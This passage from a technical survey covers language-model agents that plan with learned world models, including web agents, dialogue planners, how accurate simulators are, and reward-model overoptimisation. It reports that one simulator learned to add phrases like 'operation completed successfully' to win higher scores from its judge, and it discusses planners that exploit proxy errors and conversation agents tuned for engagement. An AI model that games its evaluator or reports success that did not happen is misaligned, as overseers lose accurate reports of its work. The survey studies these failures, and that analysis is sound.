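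RAP also improved results in mathematics and logic. On the GSM8K school math problems, an action is a sub-question and the predicted state is its answer. Ten search iterations with a vote over the resulting answers reached 51.6% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for a vote among ten ordinary answers, but each iteration takes more computation than one ordinary answer. The language model writes the answers to the sub-questions itself, so this is a search over partial texts.

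### Web agents

A website is a better test of prediction because nobody gives the agent the site's rules. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first checked whether good predictions would help. They gave GPT-4o ten possible actions on a web page, one of them correct. It chose correctly 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the real page that each action led to. This 20-point difference is roughly how much an agent could gain from perfect one-step predictions.

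The web agent built by Chae and colleagues plans with imperfect predictions. Its dynamics model is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained on about 14,000 recorded steps from WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. A full page takes about 4,000 tokens even in a simplified format, and most of it stays the same after a click. The researchers therefore matched the elements of each page with those of the next, listed what had appeared, changed or vanished, and had a language model turn the list into a short description. The dynamics model learns to predict that description. A second Llama model, trained to estimate how much of the task is complete, scores each prediction.

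*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, whose original version needs no additional training. GPT-4o proposes actions, discards those that look irrelevant, and describes what each remaining action would change. It then scores each predicted result on the scale from the charger example, averaging the scores over several simulations.

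Both teams compared their agents with one that acts without simulating and one that searches by actually clicking through the website. The second agent visits pages, resets the website to back out of dead ends, and repeats its earlier clicks to return to a promising page. All the agents in the table used GPT-4o to choose actions.

| Agent and benchmark | No simulation | Simulation | Search on real pages |
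|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer, VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| WebDreamer, Online-Mind2Web | 26.0% | 37.0% | not possible |
| WebDreamer, Mind2Web-Live | 20.2% | 25.0% | not possible |
| Chae and colleagues, WebArena | 12.8% | 16.6% | 19.2% |

These success rates come from 2024 models, so the differences between methods matter more than the absolute rates. On VisualWebArena, simulation achieved more than half the gain of real exploration. The other two WebDreamer benchmarks use live websites, where real exploration isn't an option because the sites can't be reset. The samples were small, however. Mind2Web-Live has 104 tasks, and the improvement there was five tasks.

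Simulation was much faster than real exploration. On the shopping tasks in VisualWebArena, WebDreamer took 179 seconds per task, compared with 786 for real exploration and 88 for the agent without simulation. Chae and colleagues report a similar ratio, with 140 seconds for their agent and 748 for real exploration. The exploring agent's calls to commercial models also cost 6.8 times as much as their agent's, partly because it processed screenshots.

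To check whether the improvement came from the predictions or only from comparing several actions, both teams had the scorer rate the actions directly, without predictions. WebDreamer then kept only a small part of its advantage. On a sample of 200 WebArena tasks, the success rate of Chae and colleagues' agent fell from 22.0% to 18.0%. Poor predictions can lower the success rate further. It was 17.5% when GPT-4o-mini, given two examples, replaced the trained dynamics model, and 14.5% when the model was trained to predict whole pages.

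Comparing actions also matters. On map tasks, Chae and colleagues showed the agent the predicted result of a single action and let it revise its choice. The success rate rose only from 11.6% to 13.4%, compared with 22.3% when the agent chose among several simulated actions.

GPT-4o was expensive to run as a dynamics model, so Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller one, Dreamer-7B. To produce 3.1 million training examples, a program clicked and typed on websites more or less at random, and another model described what had changed. Dreamer-7B came within two percentage points of GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. Without this training, the same small network did no better than using no simulation on two of the benchmarks.

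### How far to look ahead

The main WebDreamer results come from simulating a single step. Gu and colleagues also tried two and three steps on Online-Mind2Web, with GPT-4o as the dynamics model. Both did worse than one step, though still better than no simulation. The main problem was the actions that the model proposed inside the simulation. It tended to propose whatever would finish the task, including clicks on buttons that the predicted page did not contain. After two or three such steps, every starting action seemed to lead to success, so the scorer had little basis for ranking them.

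In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides at each step how many steps ahead to simulate, from zero up to a fixed maximum. It simulates one course of events, without comparing alternatives, and then chooses its real action with that prediction in the prompt. The simpler version asks the language model how many steps it needs, while the trained version has an extra output layer that predicts the number.

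Recorded expert behaviour shows which action to take but not how far to look ahead, so Liu and colleagues construct the missing labels. For each expert action $a^*$ in state $s$, they choose the number of steps $k$ that maximises

$$\log p(a^*\mid s,\hat\tau^{(k)})-\lambda k,$$

where $\hat\tau^{(k)}$ is the predicted future over $k$ steps and $\lambda$ is a charge for each step. Suppose the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.2 with no lookahead, 0.5 with one step, 0.6 with two and 0.62 with three. With $\lambda=0.1$, the totals are −1.61, −0.79, −0.71 and −0.78, so the label is two steps. After imitating the experts and these labels, the agent practises in the real environment with reinforcement learning, and its reward includes the same kind of charge for lookahead.

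On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the simpler version completed 41% of tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while RAP completed 29%. Liu and colleagues trained their dynamics model on ALFWorld and RAP used an untrained one, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the planning method. The fully trained version completed 88.6% of tasks, compared with 71.4% without the reinforcement learning stage and 70.7% for imitation alone. The predicted futures used to produce the labels follow the expert's own actions and so partly reveal the answer, which may be why the agent still had so much to learn in the reinforcement learning stage.

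The evidence on how far ahead to look is clearer. When the agent always looked the same number of steps ahead, success peaked at three steps and then declined, while compute use kept rising. Letting the agent choose how far to look at each step gave higher success with less compute than any fixed number of steps. It also beat choosing the number at random, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain.

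### Prediction as part of training

Instead of simulating while it acts, an agent can learn to predict during training and then act directly. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning already produces the necessary data. Each practice step records an action and the observation that followed, but ordinary training uses only the action and the reward. Their method, PaW, also trains the same network to predict the observation:

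$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda L_{\text{prediction}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is one minus the ratio of the average reward on a task to the maximum reward, so prediction matters most on tasks where the agent still fails.

The usual loss for next-token prediction was harmful here. Observations contain order numbers, product names and other unpredictable tokens, which get the largest gradients under that loss because the gradient with respect to the logit of a token with probability $p$ has size $1-p$. PaW uses the loss $1-p$ instead, which gives a gradient of size $p(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 1%, the size is then about 0.01 rather than 0.99. PaW also ignores tokens that the network already predicts with a probability above 20%.

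With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PaW raised success on ALFWorld from 70.0% to 77.9% and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 60.6% to 68.6%. With the usual loss, both scores fell below the starting point. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the data so that each action came with the wrong observation, most of the improvement disappeared (72.2% and 61.2%). The model evidently benefits from learning what its actions do, beyond any general benefit of extra text. Gains were mostly smaller with larger models. The largest gain was on WebShop, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success rose from 4% to 62%. The model had almost never earned a reward there, and prediction gave it something to learn from.

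Training took about 2% longer, and the finished agent needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but it can't check a particular action before taking it. Lu and colleagues compared PaW with other training methods and didn't test whether simulation at run time would improve results further.

### Conversations

In a conversation, the environment is a person, and the value of a message may become clear only several turns later.

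*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduces a planner called GDP-Zero and tests it on persuading people to donate to the charity Save the Children. The search uses ChatGPT alone to propose conversational moves, write the program's messages, play the potential donor and estimate the chance of success. To make that estimate, the program adds the question "Would you like to make a donation?" to the simulated conversation and samples the donor's answer several times.

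GDP-Zero's tree records only the moves, such as proposing a donation, because in a tree of exact messages one odd simulated reply would affect everything after it. Whenever the search passes through a move, it writes new messages and replies or reuses one of a few stored versions, so a move's value is an average over different reactions. After choosing a move, the program sends the stored message whose simulated conversation had the highest estimated value, which partly undoes the averaging. With about three versions to choose from, that may be the message whose simulated reader happened to respond favorably, which is optimism bias again. Yu and colleagues nevertheless found that choosing the message this way made the responses more persuasive.

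With ChatGPT as the judge, GDP-Zero's messages beat ordinary ChatGPT messages 50.9% of the time after 10 simulations and 59.3% after 50. The larger search took 740 seconds per message. A different exploration setting reached 57.8% with 10 simulations in 36 seconds, so it is hard to say how much the extra search contributed. The planner also used ChatGPT for its simulations, so the judge was not independent of the system it was judging.

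Yu and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to the systems and collected 40 responses for GDP-Zero and 35 for plain ChatGPT. The crowdworkers rated GDP-Zero as more convincing (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). Their stated probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 with ChatGPT, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Twelve minutes is too long to wait for a chatbot's reply. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCOPE, a method that plans without writing out the simulated conversations. An embedding model turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and SCOPE treats this list as a point in space. Two small networks learn from recorded conversations. One predicts how each exchange moves the point,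 and the other predicts the reward at each location. The language model proposes the candidate replies, and the tree search then works entirely with points.

The network has to produce a range of possible movements. If half of all users would answer a remark with thanks and half with anger, a network trained to minimise squared error would predict a point midway between the two, which may not correspond to any real conversation. SCOPE therefore samples from a probability distribution over movements. Chen and colleagues report that SCOPE plans 70 times faster than search with simulated text and earns more reward when time is short. It can anticipate only the kinds of reaction in its recorded conversations, and it produces no predicted replies that a person could read and check.

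CollabLLM, also from 2025, instead uses simulated users during training and rewards a reply for how well the simulated conversation goes afterwards. This removes the wait at run time, but changing the reward requires training the model again, whereas SCOPE only needs a new reward network.

The choice of reward matters more in conversation than on a website. Chen and colleagues mention that a company may want longer and more engaging conversations, which the user may not want. A planner with that goal would choose its words for their predicted effect on the user, and planning for predicted approval raises similar concerns.

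### When simulation is worth the cost

Where an agent can start over freely and check the result, a second attempt may be a better use of time than simulation. On VisualWebArena, the agent without simulation succeeded 17.6% of the time and took less than half as long as WebDreamer, so it could make two attempts in the time of one simulated attempt. If failures were independent, at least one of the two would succeed $1-0.824^2\approx 32\%$ of the time, compared with WebDreamer's 23.6%. Real failures are not independent, since an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, and something has to recognise the successful attempt.

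Simulating an action before taking it is more worthwhile when the action is hard or impossible to undo. An agent can't place an order twice and keep the better outcome, or unsend a message to a customer. If simulation costs 2p per step and prevents one mistaken £20 order in every 500 steps, it saves an average of 4p per step, which more than covers its cost. An agent could also simulate only clicks on buttons such as "Buy now" and browse search results without simulation.

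Dynamics models also help more in familiar settings. Chae and colleagues added theirs to an existing agent and tested it on Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded tasks from real websites. The success rate rose by 10 percentage points on new tasks from familiar websites, by 2.3 points on unfamiliar websites and by 0.6 points on unfamiliar kinds of website. General ability doesn't seem to fully replace experience with the setting. In the simpler version of Imagine-then-Plan, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no training on ALFWorld, was a less useful dynamics model than far smaller models trained on ALFWorld.

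## How accurate language models are as simulators

The accuracy of predicted pages and replies limits how well an agent can plan with them. Researchers measure this accuracy in two main ways. One-step accuracy is the share of single predictions that match the real outcome when the model has seen the real history. Rollout consistency applies to whole sequences, in which the model must continue from its own earlier predictions.

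### From single steps to whole rollouts

If a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, a rollout of $T$ steps is error-free with probability $p^T$. A fine-tuned model has reached 98.6% accuracy per step on simulated science experiments, so 75% of its 20-step rollouts would be error-free. On a simulated online shop, the same model's accuracy was 79%, and only 31% of 5-step rollouts would be error-free.

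Real errors are not independent. Some situations are much harder to predict than others, which makes flawless rollouts more common than the formula suggests. If a simulator is 99% accurate on half of all shopping tasks and 59% accurate on the other half, its average is still 79%, but 51% of its 5-step rollouts are flawless. Errors also cause further errors. Once a simulator has written that a drawer is empty, it will probably keep predicting an empty drawer, and the history it is continuing may become unlike any in its training data. One-step tests don't measure this, because they replace each prediction with the real observation before the simulator makes the next one.

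Some errors don't matter to a planner. A garbled product description may be harmless, while a wrong price can change which action looks best.

Wang, Todd and colleagues ran an early test of language models in 2024, using a large set of state changes from text games. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that even the strongest models were only modestly accurate when something non-trivial changed. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that the environment makes by itself, such as a pot continuing to heat after the player has walked away.

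### Prompted and fine-tuned simulators

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) reports a broader test in five text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), SciWorld (school science experiments), TextWorld (text adventure games) and StableToolBench (the outputs of software tools). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real text exactly and was also right about whether the task had succeeded.

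| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

A small fine-tuned model was far more accurate than much larger models that were only prompted. On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned model matched 49% of outputs exactly, and the prompted models matched none. Part of the gap is probably due to wording, because exact matching counts a correct paraphrase as an error. Three examples can show GPT-5 how SciWorld phrases its observations, though they can't teach it much about how a science laboratory works.

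The near-perfect scores on ALFWorld and SciWorld also depend on information that a planner may not have. In both environments, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including details hidden from the agent, such as the contents of closed drawers. An agent looking for a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen could not provide that description.

Fine-tuning needed a lot of data. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent to collect 40,000 trajectories in each of the household, science and adventure environments and 70,000 in WebShop. Accuracy in the first three levelled off at around 20,000 trajectories, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was almost as good as larger ones. Accuracy in WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 trajectories, and accuracy in StableToolBench was still improving at 160,000 samples.

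### Replaying simulated plans

To test whole rollouts, Li and colleagues let an agent complete a task inside the simulator and then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio compares the result with the agent's ordinary success rate:

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate when acting in the real environment}}.$$

The table shows averages over seven agents, all using the fine-tuned Qwen model as the simulator.

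| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

On WebShop, most of the loss occurs because agents succeed less often in the simulator than in the real shop. The simulator has to invent search results, and the product the customer wants may not be among them. When the rollout started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. An agent that can search without side effects should therefore run the real search and simulate only what follows.

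Consistency also depends on which actions the simulator was trained on. All its training trajectories came from GPT-4o. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini had ratios of about 0.7 on SciWorld and TextWorld and 0.16 on WebShop, although it succeeded so rarely on WebShop that the 0.16 depends on a few tasks. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, the researchers replaced 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories with 1,000 from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Coverage of poor actions matters for planning because a planner has to predict their results to reject them.

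The consistency ratio can hide errors because it compares only overall success rates. If an agent really succeeds on tasks 1 to 5 out of ten, and its simulated plans work only on tasks 6 to 10, the ratio is a perfect 1. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter version that compares individual trajectories. They also train simulators for behaviour consistency, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. This means preserving the agent's decisions even where a prediction's wording differs from the real text. Such training does not penalize harmless paraphrases, but a prediction that leads one agent to the right decision might still mislead another.

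### Checking the facts in a prediction

*MEMWM* (2026) proposes another alternative to exact matching, Structured State Fidelity, which extracts facts from the predicted and real states and compares them. Suppose the real state has a clean mug on the countertop, a closed fridge and an apple inside the fridge, and the simulator swaps the locations of the mug and the apple. The prediction contains the same words as the real state, so it gets a perfect score for word overlap. If we count four facts (where the mug is, that it is clean, that the fridge is closed and where the apple is), the prediction gets two right and its Structured State Fidelity is 0.5. For WebShop, the measure compares fields such as product identifiers, prices and options.

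The paper's simulator looks up notes from earlier experience before each prediction. The notes contain rules of the environment, facts about its current state and details the model tends to get wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop, fidelity rose from 0.561 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.664 after reinforcement learning, then to 0.799 with the notes added.

The paper's largest reported improvement, 206%, comes from ALFWorld, where the same model's score rose from 0.286 to 0.876. Reinforcement learning without notes already reached 0.848, so the notes added only 0.028. The starting score was also unusually low. Fine-tuning alone gave 0.815 with a much smaller Llama model, and Li and colleagues had trained the same Qwen model to near-perfect accuracy on ALFWorld.

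Better predictions led to somewhat better planning. When the Qwen2.5-7B agent switched from the fine-tuned simulator to the one with notes, with its policy unchanged, its success rate rose from 49% to 57% on ALFWorld and from 42% to 47% on WebShop. But in the science environment, agents completed less than a quarter of the tasks even though the simulators scored around 0.9. An accurate simulator doesn't help much if the agent never proposes the right action or can't recognise a good result.

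### Simulating real software

Most of these environments are small and follow fixed rules. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven kinds of software environment: tool calls, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For phones, websites and desktops, the model predicts a text description of the next screen.

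Training has three stages. The model first continues next-token training on logged interactions and on specialist text about subjects such as law and medicine. Many tool responses mostly repeat the request, so training ignores most of their tokens. The model then learns to imitate 7,094 examples, each containing reasoning about what will happen followed by the predicted output. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards predictions that a language model judge scores highly. For some of the data, programs also check the answer.

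During the last stage, the model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" because the judge gave them higher scores. The team reduced the problem with automatic checks and stricter instructions for the judge. This would be especially harmful in a planner's simulator, which would then predict success for actions that fail.

The team also built a benchmark of 2,170 predictions from real agent runs. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output and graded it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The grades run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages of correct predictions.

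| Simulator | All domains | Software engineering | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 58.7 | 68.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 64.6 | 29.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.6 | 64.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 56.4 | 65.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B, no simulator training | 54.7 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B, no simulator training | 47.7 | 47.6 | 26.0 |

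The larger model's lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point on a benchmark that its own developers built, so it is safer to call them equal. The training had a clearer effect, at least on the smaller model, which gained almost nine points. Every model scored lowest on search. A model can often work out the result of a terminal command from the history, but the results of a web search depend on facts that it may never have seen.

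The team used the larger model mainly to train agents. Reinforcement learning in 4,000 simulated office and computing environments raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the agent scored only 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the improvement came from the simulator's specialised training.

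Simulation gave one of its largest gains in web search, where predictions were least accurate. The model simulated searches in invented worlds with their own consistent facts. Training in these worlds raised the 35B agent's score for collecting information on the real web from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine for the same number of steps reached 45.6. The simulated search snippets were designed to omit complete answers, so the agent learned to open more pages. An agent can learn search habits like this from invented facts, but planning requires true ones, since an agent checking whether a particular shop has a charger in stock can't use an invented answer.

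### Model exploitation

Average accuracy can overstate how useful a simulator is, because a planner chooses the action with the highest predicted value. Suppose an agent compares 50 actions. The simulator correctly predicts the values of 49, the best of which is worth 0.8, but it predicts a value of 1 for the other, which is actually worthless. An agent choosing at random would pick the worthless action 2% of the time, but a planner would pick it every time. This is called model exploitation, and more search makes it worse by giving the planner more errors to choose from. Averaging over many predictions corrects optimism bias but not model exploitation, and replanning helps only if the action can be undone.

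The replay tests show that fine-tuned simulators sometimes predict success for plans that fail in the real environment, an error a planner could exploit. On TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside the simulator, but its actions completed only 69% of the tasks when Li and colleagues replayed them in the real game. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 100% in the simulator and 76% on replay. These agents were not searching for the simulator's errors, so a planner that tried many more plans might have found more of them.

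Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. A purchase on WebShop ends the task and can't be undone, so the agent simulated the purchase first and bought the product only if the simulator predicted success. Otherwise, it kept shopping. The table shows success rates for different limits on the number of these checks.

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
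| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Checking helped all seven agents tested, but four did best with a limit of two or four checks and lost some or most of the gain with a limit of 50. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated checks changing the agent's context and therefore its behaviour. Model exploitation could produce the same pattern. If the simulator wrongly rejects a suitable product, an agent with many checks left can keep changing its choice until it finds an unsuitable product that the simulator wrongly accepts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

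Simulated people also tend to make planning look easier than it is. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 real participants, in which many simulators were too polite and forgiving. In another study, agents succeeded much less often when a model trained on real users' messages replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. A sales agent that plans against an overly agreeable simulated customer could easily choose a message that would annoy a real one.

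The survey warns that agents trained with unfaithful simulated users overfit to the simulator's peculiarities, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The Qwen team argues that its agents' gains can't come from exploiting the simulator's flaws, because the agents also improved on real tasks. That is a good reason to trust the gains, though exploitation could still have made them smaller. In one case, training in simulation lowered a real tool-use score from 32.4 to 31.5 when the simulator had no detailed instructions, but raised it to 36.1 when it did. The team attributes the drop to unfaithful responses from the simulator, though a drop this small could also be noise.

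### Penalising uncertain predictions

Researchers who train robots from logged data encountered model exploitation earlier. MOPO, a method from 2020, deals with it by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is an estimate of the dynamics model's uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. MOPO trains several networks, each of which predicts a range of possible next states, and uses the widest range as $u$. If $u$ bounds the model's error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return, so a plan with a high penalised return also has a high real return.

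A web agent could do something similar with several simulators. It makes more sense to compare the scores of their predictions than the texts, because comparing texts would penalise harmless differences in wording. Suppose the predictions from three simulators score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2 for "Buy now", and 0.4 each for the delivery filter. "Buy now" has the higher average, 0.5, but its scores have a standard deviation of 0.36. Subtracting that as a penalty, with $\lambda=1$, lowers its score to 0.14, so the agent uses the filter.

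Penalizing actions when simulators disagree about the outcome works only if they disagree where they are wrong. Language models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake, which leaves the penalty at zero. The penalty can also make planning too cautious, because predictions vary when the outcome is random as well as when the model lacks knowledge. An action with a 50% chance of success would lose points even if the simulators predicted that chance perfectly.

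Computing parts of the environment exactly may be better. Some systems in the survey by Li and colleagues store a simulated environment's state in a real database, so a tool call runs an actual query. Others have a language model write a program that simulates the environment, which works well for games and software tools with fixed rules. Neither approach helps much when the environment is a person or the open web.

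### Predicting the reward directly

A planner needs predictions only to decide what to do, so it could predict the reward directly instead of the observation. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach for agents that write machine-learning programs. These agents write many candidate programs, each of which can take hours to run. To save time, some agents have a language model reason about how two programs would run and guess which will score higher. In earlier tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 guessed correctly only 61.5% and 58.8% of the time.

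Their main theorem is simple. Let $X$ be everything the agent knows before running anything, and let $\eta_k(X)$ be the probability that candidate $k$ will turn out best. A simulator computes its predictions from $X$, so they contain no new evidence about the real outcome. However long it reasons, its accuracy can't exceed

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \eta_k(X)\big],$$

which is the accuracy of an ideal rule that picks the likeliest winner directly from $X$.

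The theorem is about ideal rules, so it doesn't show that a real network will do better by skipping the intermediate steps. Writing out a long multiplication adds no information to the question either, but most people need to do it to get the answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the choice between the two approaches as an empirical question.

They also bound the error that simulation introduces. If a run has $H$ stages, the simulator's predicted distribution is never off by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ at any stage, and the scorer is never off by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$, then the predicted value of a candidate is wrong by at most

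$$\min\{1,\,H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\}+\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}.$$

With 20 stages, an error of 1.4% per stage and a perfect scorer, the bound is 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. A direct predictor has no error term that grows with $H$, but it still has some error, and the theorem doesn't determine which method's error is smaller.

Another argument concerns what the simulator learns. Suppose a program's log contains one bit that reports success and ten irrelevant bits. Program A succeeds 80% of the time and its irrelevant bits are 1 with probability 0.1, while program B succeeds 30% of the time and its irrelevant bits are 1 with probability 0.9. A very simple model that must use the same probability for all 11 bits will fit the logs best with

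$$\frac{0.8+10\times 0.1}{11}\approx 0.16\text{ for A},\qquad \frac{0.3+10\times 0.9}{11}\approx 0.85\text{ for B}.$$

It therefore always ranks the worse program higher. No language model is this restricted, but the example shows how fitting a whole log can make a model less accurate on the few tokens that matter. Chae and colleagues' web agent had a similar problem when its simulator learned to predict whole pages.

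Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 pairs of programs labelled by which one scored higher when run. It reads both programs and directly outputs the probability that each will score higher. It was right on 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs from the same 26 tasks, and on 71.5% of the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it. A general model of the same size got about 53%, with or without reasoning.

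In an idealised calculation, choosing among 8 candidates with a judge that is right 79.4% of the time gives as good a result as choosing among 907 with a judge right 61.5% of the time. ForeCritic also made three existing agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster. Two agents' average scores barely changed, and the third's rose from 0.527 to 0.607, although each agent ran only once on each of ten tasks. A fast judge with 56% accuracy lowered all three agents' scores.

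These results are stronger evidence for training on real outcomes than for skipping the simulation. ForeCritic learned from thousands of executed programs, while the general models had no such training. Lee and colleagues didn't compare ForeCritic with a simulator trained on the same runs. Fine-tuning also greatly improved the simulators in *From Word to World*.

A direct predictor is also tied to one objective, unlike a dynamics model, so it may need new training data if a shopper starts to care about delivery time instead of price. Predicting which program will win can favor the one with the lower average score. Suppose one program always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. A model like ForeCritic would rank the second higher because it wins slightly more often, but its average score is only 0.31. A planner that searches for the highest predicted reward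 can exploit errors in the predictor just as it can exploit errors in a simulator.

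## How true quality changes as selection gets stronger

In best-of-$n$ selection against a reward model, drawing more candidates raises the chance of finding a better response, but also of finding one that the reward model overrates. To see which effect is larger, an experimenter has to measure the true reward of the selected responses at many values of $n$. Collecting enough human judgements for this would be very expensive.

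### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as a stand-in for people. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher gold score in each pair as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. A 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family wrote responses to a wide range of instructions. Gao and colleagues selected among these responses by proxy reward and recorded the gold reward of the selected ones, on a scale where unselected responses average 0.

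As selection got stronger, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. For best-of-n, the gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how quickly the improvement wears off. The gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to the reference model's level at $d=\alpha/\beta$.

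With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, true quality peaks at $d=1.67$. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.78 nats, or about 43 candidates by the usual best-of-n formula.

| $n$ | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 128 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak, so a developer who misses the best $n$ by a factor of three loses very little gold reward. Past the peak, the gold reward also falls slowly, because $d$ grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $n$. With these values, it doesn't return to zero until $n$ reaches about 180,000.

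Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

The curve is an average over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Few people would rate that above "A sponge", so the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment.

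The experiment's main limitation is that the proxies learned from the gold model's labels and shared its GPT-3 architecture, so their errors might differ from those of a reward model trained on human choices. The experiment also can't measure errors that people make, such as choosing an answer that only looks right.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger number of candidates. In the invented example, halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it from 43 candidates to about 180,000.

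More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no better gold reward than one pass, whereas four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to selection, even if one reached that loss with a larger model and the other with more data.

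Gao and colleagues found that using a larger language model had little effect on over-optimisation. Their 6-billion-parameter model started with better responses than their 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes, so the pattern may not hold for much larger models.

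### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

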